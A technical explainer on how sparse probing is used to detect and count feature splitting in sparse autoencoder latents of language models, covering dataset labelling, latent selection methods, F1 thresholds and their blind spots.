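# Measuring feature splitting in language models with sparse probing

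## Latents, features, and what splitting means

A sparse autoencoder is a small neural network trained to break the internal activity of a larger one, usually a language model, into units that a person can study one at a time. When researchers train a wider autoencoder on the same model, several narrower units often replace one that responded to a broad topic. They call this feature splitting. Sparse probing is one way to count the narrower units. Researchers label examples by whether they show some concept, then measure how many units a simple classifier needs to recognise that concept well. The technique comes from mechanistic interpretability, the field that tries to reverse-engineer what a trained network computes, and it matters to anyone who hopes to monitor or edit a model through such units.

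### From activations to latents

A language model processes text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each layer, the model represents each token as a list of numbers, called the activation vector, and uses these numbers to compute the next layer's. The obvious way to study an activation vector is one number at a time. In layers where each number is the output of a single neuron, researchers can run a lot of text through the model and see what activates a given neuron.

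Some neurons seem dedicated to one kind of context. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (Gurnee, Nanda and colleagues, 2023) reports such neurons in the middle layers of several models, including neurons for Python code. Often, though, a neuron responds to several unrelated kinds of text. In the one-layer model studied in *Towards Monosemanticity* (Bricken, Templeton and colleagues, 2023), a single neuron responded to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text. Such neurons are usually called polysemantic, and the leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that the network represents more properties than it has neurons. Each property would have its own direction in the space of activations, a mixture of many neurons, and these directions would overlap.

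Overlap does little harm as long as few properties are present at once. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (Shi, Li and colleagues, 2026) gives a simple example, in which three properties are represented by three arrows of length one in a plane, at 120 degrees to each other. If only the first property is present, with strength t, projecting the activation onto the three arrows gives t, −t/2 and −t/2, and setting the negative values to zero recovers the correct strengths exactly. If all three are present equally, the arrows cancel and the activation is zero, the same as when none are present.

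A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is an attempt to find such directions without knowing in advance what they stand for. It has one hidden layer, usually much wider than the activation vector, and the units of that layer are its latents. Given an activation vector $a$, the encoder computes a value for every latent, and the decoder rebuilds the activation from those values:

$$z = \mathrm{ReLU}(W_{\text{enc}}\,a + b_{\text{enc}})$$

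$$\hat{a} = W_{\text{dec}}\,z + b_{\text{dec}}$$

ReLU sets negative numbers to zero, so most latents can have an activation of exactly zero. Row $i$ of $W_{\text{enc}}$, together with a bias, determines when latent $i$ is active. Column $i$ of $W_{\text{dec}}$ is the direction that the latent adds to the reconstruction when it is active. The row and column can point in different directions, so knowing which inputs activate a latent is not enough to know which direction it adds. When Neel Nanda replicated the work of Bricken and colleagues on another small model, he found a median cosine similarity of only 0.5 between a latent's encoder and decoder directions (1 means that two vectors point the same way, 0 that they are perpendicular).

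Training minimises, on average over a large number of activations,

$$\mathcal{L} = \lVert a - \hat{a} \rVert_2^2 + \lambda \lVert z \rVert_1 .$$

The first term is the reconstruction error. The second is the sparsity penalty, which is the sum of the latents' values times a coefficient $\lambda$ that the researcher sets. Because every active latent adds to the loss, training favours reconstructing each activation from a few latents. Newer designs control sparsity differently. TopK autoencoders keep only a fixed number of the largest values on each input, and JumpReLU autoencoders learn a threshold for each latent.

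The set of latents is often called a dictionary. Its width is the number of latents, and its L0 is the average number active on one input. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries with widths from 512 to 131,072 on a layer of 512 neurons. *A is for Absorption* (Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues, 2024) mostly uses Gemma Scope, a public collection of SAEs that Google DeepMind trained on its Gemma 2 models. One of those SAEs has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59, so a typical token activates fewer than one latent in 250. Researchers choose the width, so it does not show how many features the model has. Shi and colleagues point to the Gemma Scope release's warning that a dictionary of 30 million latents would not establish that the model has 30 million features.

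### Latent, feature, concept

The word "feature" has several meanings in this literature, which causes confusion. Bricken and colleagues use it both for directions in the model and for the hidden units of their autoencoder. Gurnee and colleagues use it for an interpretable property of the input that most people would recognise, and they acknowledge that the field has no agreed definition. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) adds circuit nodes to the list of things called features. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (2025) attributes the confusion to blurring a distinction that philosophers routinely draw, between the vehicle of a representation (the internal thing that does the representing) and its content (what it represents).

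When studying feature splitting, it helps to distinguish latents, features, and labelled concepts. A *latent* is a unit in the hidden layer of an SAE. A *feature* is a property that the language model itself represents, and the working assumption is that it does so along a direction in its activations. A *labelled concept* is a property, such as "starts with L", that people define and then mark as present or absent in each example.

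Latents, features and concepts do not necessarily correspond. An SAE study has to show whether its latents match the model's features, which is why Shi and colleagues prefer the neutral word "latent". A concept may not match a single feature either. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026) requires a feature's activation to predict the concept and also matter causally to it. It cautions that although researchers have found a direction that steers a model towards or away from refusing requests, the model may represent refusal in other ways too, across several layers and components. So if no single latent matches "starts with L", the SAE may have divided up a feature that the model does have, or the model may never have represented the concept along one direction.

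### Probes and how to score them

A linear probe is the standard tool for asking whether a labelled concept is readable from a model's activations. One collects activations for many labelled examples and fits a logistic regression,

$$p(\text{concept present}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a + b)}},$$

where the vector $w$ and the number $b$ are what training adjusts. A probe that may use the whole activation vector is a dense probe. A good score on examples held out from training means that the information is there in a form that a weighted sum can pick up. It does not mean that the model uses it. Even networks with random, untrained weights make many properties of their input linearly readable, as Shi and colleagues note, so a claim about use needs an intervention on the model as well.

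Concepts worth probing for tend to be rare, which makes plain accuracy a poor score. Suppose that 100 passages out of 1,000 are about mathematics, and that a probe marks 80 passages as mathematical, 60 of them correctly. It is right on 940 passages, or 94%, but a probe that always answered "no" would reach 90%. Precision and recall are more telling. Precision is the share of the probe's positives that are right, here 60/80 = 0.75. Recall is the share of the true cases that it finds, 60/100 = 0.60. The F1 score is their harmonic mean:

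$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times \text{precision} \times \text{recall}}{\text{precision} + \text{recall}} = \frac{2 \times 0.75 \times 0.60}{0.75 + 0.60} \approx 0.67 .$$

The harmonic mean stays close to the lower of precision and recall, so a probe cannot get a high F1 by marking everything or only the few easiest cases.

One can score a single neuron or latent in the same way, by counting each activation as a positive prediction. Its precision and recall together then give evidence about its granularity. Gurnee and colleagues read high precision with low recall as a hint that the unit represents something narrower than the label, such as French nouns when the label is French text. Low precision with high recall suggests that the unit represents something broader or is polysemantic.

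### Feature splitting

Bricken and colleagues introduced the term "feature splitting" for a pattern they saw when comparing dictionaries of increasing width on the same model, with the sparsity coefficient held fixed. Their clearest case is base64, a way of writing arbitrary data as a string of letters, digits and a couple of symbols. The dictionary with 512 latents had one latent for base64, which seemed to be active on every token of such strings. The dictionary with 4,096 latents had three, which together appeared to cover the same tokens, and the one with 16,384 had many more.

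One of the three latents responded mainly to letters and another to digits. The third looked arbitrary until the researchers noticed that it responded to base64 strings that decode to readable text. Distinguishing digits helps predict the next token because the tokenizer joins neighbouring digits, so a single-digit token cannot be followed by a token that begins with a digit. The digit latent does indeed support digits as the next token much less than the letter latent does.

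Chanin and colleagues use a more familiar illustration, a "math" latent that splits into "algebra" and "geometry". *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) puts the idea into symbols. A broad latent $\theta$ splits into $\theta_1, \ldots, \theta_r$ when

$$\theta \approx \bigcup_{j=1}^{r} \theta_j \quad \text{and} \quad \theta_j \cap \theta_l \approx \emptyset \ \text{ for } j \neq l,$$

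so that the narrow latents jointly cover the broad one and hardly overlap. Real dictionaries are messier than this. Base64 that decodes to readable text itself consists largely of letters and digits, so those three categories are not cleanly exclusive. Bricken and colleagues also followed a group of latents for mathematical and scientific prose through the three widths and found something more tangled than a family tree, with latents merging as well as splitting from one width to the next.

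It is still unclear what feature splitting implies about the model. Bricken and colleagues conjectured that an ideal set of very specific features exists, many of them close together in direction, and that a narrow dictionary returns blurred versions of them. The more specific latents they found are associated with different predictions. Their general latent for "the" in mathematical prose raises the probability of words like "denominator" and "theorem", while a machine-learning version in a wider dictionary favours "dataset" and "classifier". If the conjecture is right, choosing the correct width matters less than it might seem, and a narrow dictionary is a usable summary of a wide one.

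But the training objective can also cause splitting when there are no finer features to find. Shi and colleagues describe a test by Makelov and colleagues (2025) on artificial data with exactly two underlying features, each a round cloud of points in a 100-dimensional space. A dictionary of 1,000 randomly constructed latents achieved a lower combined loss than the best dictionary with two latents, for penalty weights up to about 7. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) argues that dictionary learning inevitably splits hierarchies, so the absence of a broad latent is weak evidence that the model lacks the broad feature. A split alone therefore doesn't establish anything about the model. These results don't show that the base64 split was an artefact, though, and the digit latent's behaviour suggests that it wasn't.

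Chanin and colleagues note that splitting is harmless for many purposes. If the pieces are easy to identify, one analyst may want a single broad latent and another may prefer its parts. Splitting can even be the interesting result, as with a latent that picks out base64 with readable text inside, which nobody had looked for. But the pieces are not always easy to identify. In GPT-2 small, an early OpenAI language model, Makelov and colleagues found a simple binary property, concerning the position of names in a sentence, spread over at least ten latents. Each was active on a small set of prompts with no theme they could identify.

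Splitting matters most to someone who wants to use a latent as a detector. If 60 of the 100 mathematical passages in the earlier example are algebra and 40 are geometry, a latent that is active on all the algebra and nothing else has a precision of 1.0, a recall of 0.60 and an F1 of 0.75. That F1 is higher than that of the probe above, yet the latent misses every geometry passage. Someone who looked only at the passages where it is most active would see only mathematics and might well label it "mathematics", because that kind of inspection tests precision but not recall. *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) describes the same risk for punctuation, where a wide dictionary can have separate latents for commas, periods and question marks but none for punctuation in general. Someone who knows all the latents that a concept has split into can simply monitor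 them together. But nobody has a ready list of them for something like deceptive behaviour, which Chanin and colleagues give as an example of what people would like latents to track.

Missing cases can also come from what Chanin and colleagues named feature absorption. A latent that seems to track a general concept does not activate on some cases because a more specific latent carries the concept's direction there. In their example, a latent that is active on most words starting with S is inactive on "short", where a latent for that word supplies the "starts with S" direction instead.

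Bricken and colleagues defined splitting as a comparison between dictionaries, but most people have a single SAE and want to know how it represents a particular concept. They can use a k-sparse probe, a linear classifier limited to k latents that must first be selected from thousands. If one latent predicts the label about as well as five do, the concept probably has not split. If the second and third each improve the prediction a lot, it probably has. The probe is trained on latents and human-supplied labels, not on the model's own features, so flaws in either the latents or the labels can mislead it.

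## Labelling a concept and fitting the probe

Labelling problems cause many misleading sparse-probing scores. Much of the practical advice comes from Gurnee and colleagues, who used sparse probes in 2023 to look for concepts in individual neurons in language models. Nearly all of their advice also applies to SAE latents.

### What the negative examples rule out

A labelled dataset needs positive examples, where the concept is present, and negative examples, where it is absent. The choice of negatives largely determines what a good score means. Suppose the concept is "is a politician" and the dataset contains only people's names, some of them politicians'. A neuron for politicians would separate the two groups, but so would a neuron that responds to anything political, including the phrase "The Democratic Party", because none of the negatives are political. If the negatives were random tokens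 instead, a neuron that responds to people in general would score almost as well as one for politicians, because few random tokens name a person.

No set of negatives removes every alternative of this kind, but one can include negatives that have a concept that usually accompanies the target, but not the target itself. For politicians, these would be political phrases that name nobody and names of people outside politics. Gurnee and colleagues did this in several of their datasets. When the concept was the tense of a verb, they drew the negatives only from other verbs, so that a probe could not score well just by recognising verbs. For the numerators of fractions, half the negatives were tokens from denominators and half were random.

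The researchers took the most care over compound words, such as "social security" and "prime factors". For each of 21 phrases, they collected 2,000 short passages that end in the phrase. As negative examples, they collected 4,000 that end in its first word followed by a different word, and 4,000 that end in its second word preceded by a different word. Many single neurons separated the phrase from the negative examples almost perfectly. But when the researchers ran the same neurons over a much wider range of text, the neurons also responded to many unrelated phrases. One that had looked like a detector for "prime factors" was also active on "International Coven". The negative examples had ruled out very little besides neurons that respond to "prime" alone or "factors" alone.

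### One token or a whole passage

Some concepts apply to a single token, such as "starts with L", and the probe's input is the list of latent values at that token. Others apply to a whole passage, such as "is written in French". For these, the usual method is to average each latent's value over all the tokens, which gives one list of values per passage. An alternative is to give every token the passage's label and sample tokens at random. This works if the relevant latent is active throughout the passage, but it may be active only under narrower conditions that nobody knows in advance.

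Averaging a latent's activation over a passage discards which tokens it was active on. In a French passage of 100 tokens, 20 of them nouns, a latent with a value of 0.5 on every token has the same average as a latent with a value of 2.5 on each noun and zero elsewhere. A probe on the averages therefore can't distinguish a latent for French from a latent for French nouns. Gurnee and colleagues acknowledge this, and they then recorded the activation on every token for the language neurons they highlighted. Taking the maximum instead of the mean doesn't help, since both latents would still be active somewhere in every French passage. Karvonen, Rager and colleagues (2025) tried both in *SAEBench*, a suite of tests for comparing SAEs, and kept the mean because it gave slightly higher accuracy.

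Averaging activations over whole passages can hide splits. Suppose that a "French" latent has split into one for nouns, one for verbs and so on. Almost every French passage contains a noun, so the noun latent alone would identify French passages nearly perfectly. A second latent would add almost nothing, so the concept would look unsplit. Passage averages are adequate for checking whether an SAE has any latent related to a concept, but counting the pieces requires labels for individual tokens.

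Passages also contain text unrelated to the label. Source code files often open with a licence in plain English, so Gurnee and colleagues ignored the first 50 tokens of each file, and Karvonen and colleagues dropped the first 150 characters. To probe for facts about people, such as gender or occupation, Gurnee and colleagues used only the surname, because first names correlate with gender. They also included each name at most three times per dataset so that a few individuals wouldn't dominate the result.

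### Rare concepts

Concepts worth probing for tend to be rare, so researchers usually build datasets in which positives are much more common than in ordinary text. In the datasets of Gurnee and colleagues, positives make up 11% to 50% of examples. The higher share of positives makes the probe easier to train, but it can also make a latent look far more precise than it is on ordinary text.

A latent's precision and F1 depend on how common the concept is in the test set. Suppose a latent is active on every token in the title of a paper and on 1% of all other tokens. On a test set of 1,000 title tokens and 1,000 others, it has 10 false positives, a precision of 0.99 and an F1 of about 0.995. In running text, where perhaps one token in 1,000 belongs to a title, the same latent would have about 10 false positives for each title token, giving a precision of 0.09 and an F1 of 0.17.

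Gurnee and colleagues found a real example in arXiv papers, where one neuron had an F1 above 0.95 for tokens in titles. But titles made up less than half of all the tokens that activated it. The rest were section headings, which are so rare among random negatives that they hardly affected the score. An F1 therefore means little unless the share of positives in the test set is known, and one should always look at what else activates the chosen latents in ordinary text.

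Having very few positives also means that some latents will match them by chance. The SAE described earlier has about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 59. If we assume for simplicity that all latents are active equally often and independently of the label, each is active on roughly 0.36% of tokens. With only ten positive examples, about nine latents would be active on two or more of them by chance. Latents therefore have to be chosen using only training examples, because picking the best match among thousands of latents on the test set will give a score that is too high.

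When positives are the minority, researchers usually give them more weight in the probe's loss, so that both classes count equally overall. Gurnee and colleagues did so in all their experiments. The extra weight favours recall over precision, and lowering the probe's decision threshold has a similar effect.

### Why first letters became the standard test

Concepts such as "French" have borderline cases that are hard to label. The French neurons that Gurnee and colleagues found also respond to French names in English text, and many of the programming-language neurons they found are inactive in code comments. Whether these cases count as errors depends on how one defines "French" or "code".

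First letters avoid this. A short program can label every token in a model's vocabulary by its first letter, without human annotators or disputes over the labels. Each token has exactly one first letter, so every token that starts with another letter can serve as a negative. Each word also implies its first letter, which provides thousands of parent and child pairs for studying absorption. These advantages explain why the task that Chanin and colleagues used has become a standard test, and why Karvonen and colleagues included it in their suite.

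Chanin and colleagues keep only tokens made up of English letters, with an optional space in front. They place each token in a prompt that gives a few worked examples, such as "tartan has the first letter: T", and ends with an unfinished one, such as "dog has the first letter:". The model, a version of Gemma 2 with about two billion parameters, should continue with D. With ten worked examples, it names the first letter well for tokens of any length, although it gets worse at spelling out whole words as they get longer. So the model has the first-letter information, which we cannot assume for other concepts.

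The researchers record the activation at the token "dog" rather than at the end of the prompt. The model processes text from left to right, so at that point it has not yet reached the question about "dog", and the activation contains information only about the token and the text before it. The activation is taken from the residual stream, the running vector to which each layer of the model adds its output. The researchers use these activations both to train a dense probe for each of the 26 letters and to compute the SAE's latents. They train on 80% of the data and report results only on the remaining 20%.

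The dense probe shows how well any linear method could be expected to do. If it also does poorly, the SAE is not the reason for a low score. The dense probe does well on first letters, and no single latent in any of the SAEs that Chanin and colleagues tested matched it on average.

The first-letter task can't show whether a latent for L is also active on digits or Chinese characters, because the dataset contains neither. All the tokens also appear in the same kind of prompt, and a latent may behave differently in ordinary prose. Most importantly, first letters are unusually clearly defined, so a method that works on them may still fail on a concept like deception.

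### Choosing k latents out of thousands

Let $z_i$ be the list of latent values for example $i$, and let $y_i$ be 1 if the concept is present and −1 if it is absent. The ideal k-sparse probe solves

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\log\!\left(1+e^{-y_i(w\cdot z_i+b)}\right)\quad\text{subject to}\quad \lVert w\rVert_0\le k .$$

The sum is the usual logistic regression loss, which is small when the probe gives the correct label a high probability. The constraint allows at most $k$ of the weights in $w$ to be nonzero.

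This problem would be easy without the constraint, which in principle requires comparing every possible set of $k$ latents. An SAE with 16,384 latents has about 134 million pairs, 733 billion triples and nearly $10^{19}$ sets of five. If fitting a probe took a millisecond, trying all the pairs for a single concept would take a day and a half, and trying all the triples would take 23 years. So in practice people use a shortcut to choose the latents and then fit the probe.

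The simplest shortcut is the *difference of class means*. For each latent $j$, one subtracts its average over the negatives $N$ from its average over the positives $P$,

$$s_j=\frac{1}{|P|}\sum_{i\in P}z_{ij}-\frac{1}{|N|}\sum_{i\in N}z_{ij},$$

and keeps the $k$ latents with the highest scores. This takes a fraction of a second and there is nothing to tune. It does favour latents whose values happen to be large. The F-statistic, a standard measure from the analysis of variance, corrects for that by dividing the variation between the two classes by the variation within them.

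*Mutual information* measures how much knowing a latent's value reduces uncertainty about the label. It detects any kind of relationship, such as one where a latent's middling values indicate the concept but its high and low values do not. But the final probe is linear and can't use such a latent on its own, so this generality is mostly wasted here. Mutual information is also slow to estimate.

All these scores are computed for each latent separately, which is a problem when a concept has split. Suppose a test for "starts with L" has 100 positives, 70 in lower case and 30 in upper case. Latent A is active on all 70 lower-case tokens, latent B on 60 of the same 70, and latent C on the 30 upper-case ones. Each has a value of 1 when active, and none is active on a negative. The differences of means are 0.7, 0.6 and 0.3, so the top two are A and B. Together they detect only the 70 lower-case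 tokens, for an F1 of 0.82, the same as A alone. A and C together would detect all 100. Anyone who selected latents by difference of means would see no improvement from $k=1$ to $k=2$ and wrongly conclude that the concept hasn't split.

*L1-penalised regression* considers all the latents together. One trains a logistic regression on every latent with an added penalty,

$$\min_{w,\,b}\ L(w,b)+\alpha\lVert w\rVert_1 ,$$

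where $L$ is the loss above and $\alpha$ sets the strength of the penalty, and then keeps the $k$ latents with the largest weights. An SAE's own training often uses the same kind of penalty, but on the values of the latents, whereas this one applies to the weights of the probe. A weight stays at exactly zero unless raising it would reduce the loss by more than it adds to the penalty. In the example, A covers everything that B covers, so B's weight stays at zero. C covers new tokens and gets a positive weight, provided $\alpha$ is not too large. The drawbacks are that someone has to choose $\alpha$, that a latent with small values needs a large weight and so pays a higher penalty, and that fitting all the latents at once takes longer.

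Gurnee and colleagues added two methods. The first, *adaptive thresholding*, trains a probe on many units, drops those with the smallest weights and retrains on the rest, repeating until only a few remain. Each round ranks the remaining units again, which makes the ranking more reliable than one made in a single step. The method also produces a probe at each size along the way, so it is useful for seeing how the score changes over a wide range of $k$.

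*Optimal sparse probing* tackles the original problem directly by training a support vector machine, a linear classifier with a slightly different loss, with at most $k$ non-zero weights. The algorithm repeatedly rules out groups of subsets that cannot contain the best one, until it can prove that no remaining subset beats the one it has found. This guarantee is limited in practice because Gurnee and colleagues ran the method only on the 50 neurons with the greatest difference of means and stopped it after 60 seconds, a limit it often reached for larger $k$.

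Optimal subsets also make splits harder to count, because the best pair of latents need not include the best single latent. With a fixed ranking, the top three latents are the top two plus one more, so we can ask what the third added. With optimal subsets, an imprecise latent that covers most L words could be the best choice for $k=1$, while the best pair is one latent for lower case and one for upper case. The improvement from $k=1$ to $k=2$ is then not due to any one added latent.

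### How much the choice of method matters

Gurnee and colleagues compared most of these methods on neurons. The table shows F1 scores on held-out data, averaged over models and concepts, using the best layer for each combination.

| Selection method | k = 1 | k = 2 | k = 5 | k = 8 | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random neurons | 0.573 | 0.629 | 0.712 | 0.755 | 0.3 |
| Difference of means | 0.832 | 0.857 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
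| F-statistic | 0.832 | 0.856 | 0.880 | 0.890 | 0.3 |
| Mutual information | 0.831 | 0.851 | 0.876 | 0.886 | 32.2 |
| L1-penalised weights | 0.818 | 0.853 | 0.890 | 0.906 | 7.8 |
| Optimal sparse probing | 0.831 | 0.861 | 0.891 | 0.902 | 53.0 |

The differences between the deliberate methods are small, and the one that needs the least compute does about as well as any for one neuron. The methods that consider neurons together outperform the others as $k$ grows, as one would expect if the simple rankings pick redundant neurons. Random neurons do surprisingly well, but they may not have been entirely random, because the researchers had first narrowed each layer to the 1,024 neurons with the greatest difference of means.

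These results support using the difference of means if the only goal is a good classifier. I would be more careful when counting splits, because the quantity of interest is then the rise in F1 rather than its level. From $k=1$ to $k=2$, F1 rises by an average of 0.025 with the difference of means and 0.035 with L1-penalised weights. These rises fall on either side of 0.03, which people usually take as the sign of a split. They are averages over neurons, not thresholds for latents, but they show that the selection method alone can change the count.

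Gurnee and colleagues recommend the difference of means when speed matters most, adaptive thresholding for a sweep over many values of $k$, and optimal sparse probing for a formal guarantee. They also suggest using a fast method to find promising neurons and layers, then a slower one to check the result.

### Refitting, and latents that count against the concept

After choosing the $k$ latents, one discards the selection scores and trains a new logistic regression on those latents alone. Difference of means and mutual information only rank the latents, so they require a separate classifier. L1-penalised regression does produce a classifier, but its weights are unsuitable once most of the latents are removed, because the penalty pulled them all towards zero and each was fitted jointly with the others. Refitting removes both distortions, so the F1 score reflects how well the $k$ latents classify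 the concept by themselves.

The sign of the weights also matters. Chanin and colleagues select latents by the magnitude of their weights, so they can choose one with a large negative weight. For example, a probe for L words might use a latent that is active on tokens with an "l" near the start, such as "light" and "black". Adding a latent for tokens that start with "bl" would improve the probe, because a negative weight on it would cancel false positives such as "black". F1 would rise, possibly enough to look like a split, even though the new latent covers no L words.

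Papers differ on whether to rank latents by signed score or by magnitude. For the single best latent, Chanin and colleagues describe taking the highest positive weight. Gurnee and colleagues define the difference of means as an absolute value in one place and with its sign in another. In a different test in the same suite, Karvonen and colleagues rank latents by signed scores because they want only those that contribute to the target class. Signed scores seem right for splitting too. Anyone who selects by magnitude can easily check the signs afterwards and leave out the negative latents when counting pieces.

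A single latent can also be chosen without sparse probing, by training a dense probe on the model's activations and picking the latent whose encoder direction has the highest cosine similarity to the probe's weights. Chanin and colleagues compared this method with a probe at $k=1$ on first letters, using the Gemma Scope SAEs for the first ten layers, and got nearly identical F1 scores. They used encoder similarity for their main single-latent results because it is simpler and takes less computation. However, most letters have one or two latents that stand out clearly from the others, so almost any sensible method would find them. The agreement is therefore weaker evidence that the two methods would match on concepts for which no latent stands out.

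### The 2023 study on neurons

Gurnee and colleagues developed these methods in a study of seven models from the Pythia family, which the research group EleutherAI trained on the same data in the same order. The models have between 70 million and 6.9 billion parameters, and between 12,288 and 524,288 neurons. The researchers probed for more than 100 concepts in ten categories, including programming languages, parts of speech, LaTeX markup and facts about named people. They fitted separate probes for each model, layer, concept and selection method, over a range of values of $k$.

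On average, larger models represented a concept with fewer neurons, but the effect of size varied by concept. Some concepts had a dedicated neuron only in larger models. The representation of parts of speech and compound words hardly changed with size. A few simple properties of the text, such as being in capitals, were spread across more neurons in larger models, perhaps because those models have neurons for more specific cases.

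The researchers also tested whether the models used some of the neurons they found. Setting one French neuron to zero in the smallest model raised the prediction loss on French text by an average of 8%. Doing the same in the largest model raised it by 0.2%. Removing a neuron that predicted a person's gender or occupation had very little effect on the model's answers.

The probes found no sparse representation for two kinds of concept. One was whether a factual statement is false, for which performance kept improving until the probe used about 1,000 neurons. The other was whether a token has a particular prefix or suffix, although a dense probe did fairly well. Gurnee and colleagues suspect that the model doesn't need special neurons for prefixes, because the token's embedding (the vector that enters the model's first layer) already contains the information.

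This differs from the first-letter task, even though a first letter is just a very short prefix, probably because the studies examined different parts of the model. Chanin and colleagues studied SAEs that decompose the residual stream, which starts out as the token's embedding, whereas Gurnee and colleagues probed neurons inside the layers. The individual coordinates of the residual stream have no particular reason to line up with concepts, so sparse probing would make little sense there without an SAE to supply the units.

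### Settings in use

"Sparse probing" of SAEs can refer to quite different procedures. Chanin and colleagues train an L1-penalised regression (coefficient 0.01) on the first-letter labels, then keep the top $k$ latents by weight and refit, for $k$ from 1 to 15. They score the result by F1 because many SAEs are extreme in either precision or recall. First-letter latents tend to have high precision but low recall in SAEs with a low L0, and high recall but low precision in those with a high L0.

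The sparse-probing test of Karvonen and colleagues selects $k$ latents by difference of means, for speed, and then fits a logistic regression on them. It has 35 yes-or-no tasks from five datasets, covering professions, product reviews, languages, programming languages and news topics. Each task has 4,000 training and 1,000 test examples, at least 20% of them positive. Passages are cut to 128 tokens, and activations are averaged over the passage. The test reports accuracy for $k$ = 1, 2 and 5.

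This is a reasonable way to rank SAEs, which is the suite's purpose, but a poor way to count splits. The labels apply to whole passages, which has the drawback described above, and the jump from $k=2$ to $k=5$ skips 3 and 4, which one would want to see. The suite's separate absorption test is closer to the approach of Chanin and colleagues. That test splits the model's vocabulary into training and test tokens and fits first-letter probes for $k$ up to 10.

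A later addition to the suite, sae-probes, builds on work by Kantamneni and colleagues. According to Chanin (2026), in *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, its two main changes are that it uses 113 datasets instead of five and that it fits logistic regression with an L1 penalty whose strength it sets by cross-validation. Cross-validation tries several strengths and keeps the one that best predicts examples left out of the fit. Chanin considers sae-probes the most reliable of the metrics he audited. Choosing the strength separately for each concept seems sensible, because a coefficient of 0.01 that suits first letters may be too strong or too weak for another concept.

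Scores from these procedures are not comparable. An accuracy of 0.80 on passages and an F1 of 0.80 on single tokens measure different properties of an SAE, even at the same $k$.

### The procedure in brief

To study how one SAE represents one concept:

1. Define the concept and list what usually accompanies it. Collect negatives that have each companion without the concept.
2. Label single tokens if possible, and record every latent's value at those tokens. For a concept that belongs to a whole passage, average over the passage.
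3. Set aside 20% of the examples for testing. Choose latents and fit probes on the other 80% only.
4. Train a dense probe on the model's activations, to see how well any linear classifier can do.
5. Rank the latents, preferably with a method that considers them together, such as L1-penalised regression. Note the sign of each weight.
6. For each $k$ from 1 to about 10 or 15, fit a new logistic regression on the top $k$ latents.
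7. Compute F1, precision and recall on the test examples for every $k$, and note the share of positives.
8. Run the chosen latents over ordinary text and look at everything that activates them.

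## Counting splits from the probe's F1 curve

Chanin and colleagues fit a probe for each value of k, which gives a curve of F1 scores. Each time k increases by one, they count the added latent as a further split if F1 rises by more than 0.03.

### The letters L and N

The main example is the letter L in a Gemma Scope SAE for the model's first layer, with about 16,000 latents and an L0 of 105. Two latents in this SAE have encoder directions close to the dense probe for L. Latent 7112 is active on tokens that start with a lower-case l, such as "la" and "li", and latent 7657 is active on tokens that start with a capital L, in strings such as "LIFT" and "Louise". Going from one latent to two raises F1 by about 0.08, and each latent after that adds less than 0.01. For N, no additional latent raises F1 by as much as 0.01. The rule therefore gives two latents for L and one for N.

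Chanin and colleagues chose the threshold by looking at such curves. Where they could see a split, F1 rose by 0.05 to 0.1. They report that any threshold between 0.01 and 0.05 detects splits well, so they took the midpoint, 0.03. This is reasonable for first letters, where there is a clear gap between the large steps and the small ones. Other concepts may not have such a gap, so it is worth plotting the curve before applying the threshold.

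A constructed example shows where a step comes from. A test set has 1,000 tokens that start with L, 600 in lower case and 400 in upper case. One latent is active on all the lower-case tokens, another on all the upper-case ones, and neither is active on anything else. With k = 1, the probe uses the lower-case latent, which has a precision of 1 and a recall of 0.6:

$$F_1 = \frac{2 \times 1 \times 0.6}{1 + 0.6} = 0.75 .$$

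With k = 2 it finds every token, and F1 is 1. The step is 0.25, far above the threshold.

More generally, if the latents chosen so far make no false positives and have a combined recall of $r$, then adding another perfectly precise latent that covers a further share $p$ of the positives raises F1 by

$$\frac{2(r+p)}{1+r+p} - \frac{2r}{1+r} = \frac{2p}{(1+r)(1+r+p)} .$$

The step depends on $r$ as well as $p$, so the same latent can count as a split in one SAE and not in another. A latent that covers 5% of the L tokens raises F1 by 0.08 if the earlier latents cover 10% of them, but by only 0.027 if they cover 90%. When two clean latents together cover all the positives, the second must cover at least 6% of them to count as a split. The actual step of 0.08 for L would correspond to a first latent that covers about 85% of the tokens and a second that covers the remaining 15%, though real latents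 are not this clean.

Across the Gemma Scope SAEs with about 16,000 and 65,000 latents, Chanin and colleagues found more splits per letter at lower L0. One plausible reason is that a sparser SAE activates fewer latents per token, which favors a single latent for "capital L" over separate latents for "capital" and "L". But part of the trend could come from the measure. First-letter latents in sparse SAEs tend to have low recall, and under the formula, an added latent of a given size produces a larger step when recall is low. Absorption also becomes more common at low L0 and can produce steps too.

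### Splits too fine to register

The rule has a blind spot for concepts that divide into many small pieces. If a concept is split equally among $m$ latents that never overlap and never activate on anything else, then $j$ of them have a precision of 1 and a recall of $j/m$. The F1 score and the step to the next latent are

$$F_1(j) = \frac{2j}{m+j}, \qquad F_1(j+1) - F_1(j) = \frac{2m}{(m+j)(m+j+1)} .$$

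The steps shrink as $j$ grows, so the largest is the one from k = 1 to k = 2, which equals $2m/((m+1)(m+2))$. This step is above the threshold of 0.03 for 63 pieces and below it for 64. With 64 or more pieces, no step reaches the threshold, so the rule returns one latent and no split. The table shows how the result changes as the number of pieces grows, if one counts latents until the first step below the threshold.

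| Equal pieces | F1 at k = 1 | Step from k = 1 to k = 2 | Latents counted | F1 where the count stops |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.67 | 0.333 | 2 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 0.18 | 0.152 | 10 | 1.00 |
| 30 | 0.06 | 0.060 | 15 | 0.67 |
| 50 | 0.04 | 0.038 | 8 | 0.28 |
| 63 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 2 | 0.06 |
| 64 | 0.03 | 0.030 | 1 | 0.03 |

The count is correct up to 17 pieces if the sweep over k goes far enough. Beyond 17 pieces, a finer split gives a lower count when it should give a higher one. The threshold matters more here than it does for L and N. With a threshold of 0.05, the rule fails to detect a split into 37 equal pieces, while with 0.01 it fails only at 197 or more.

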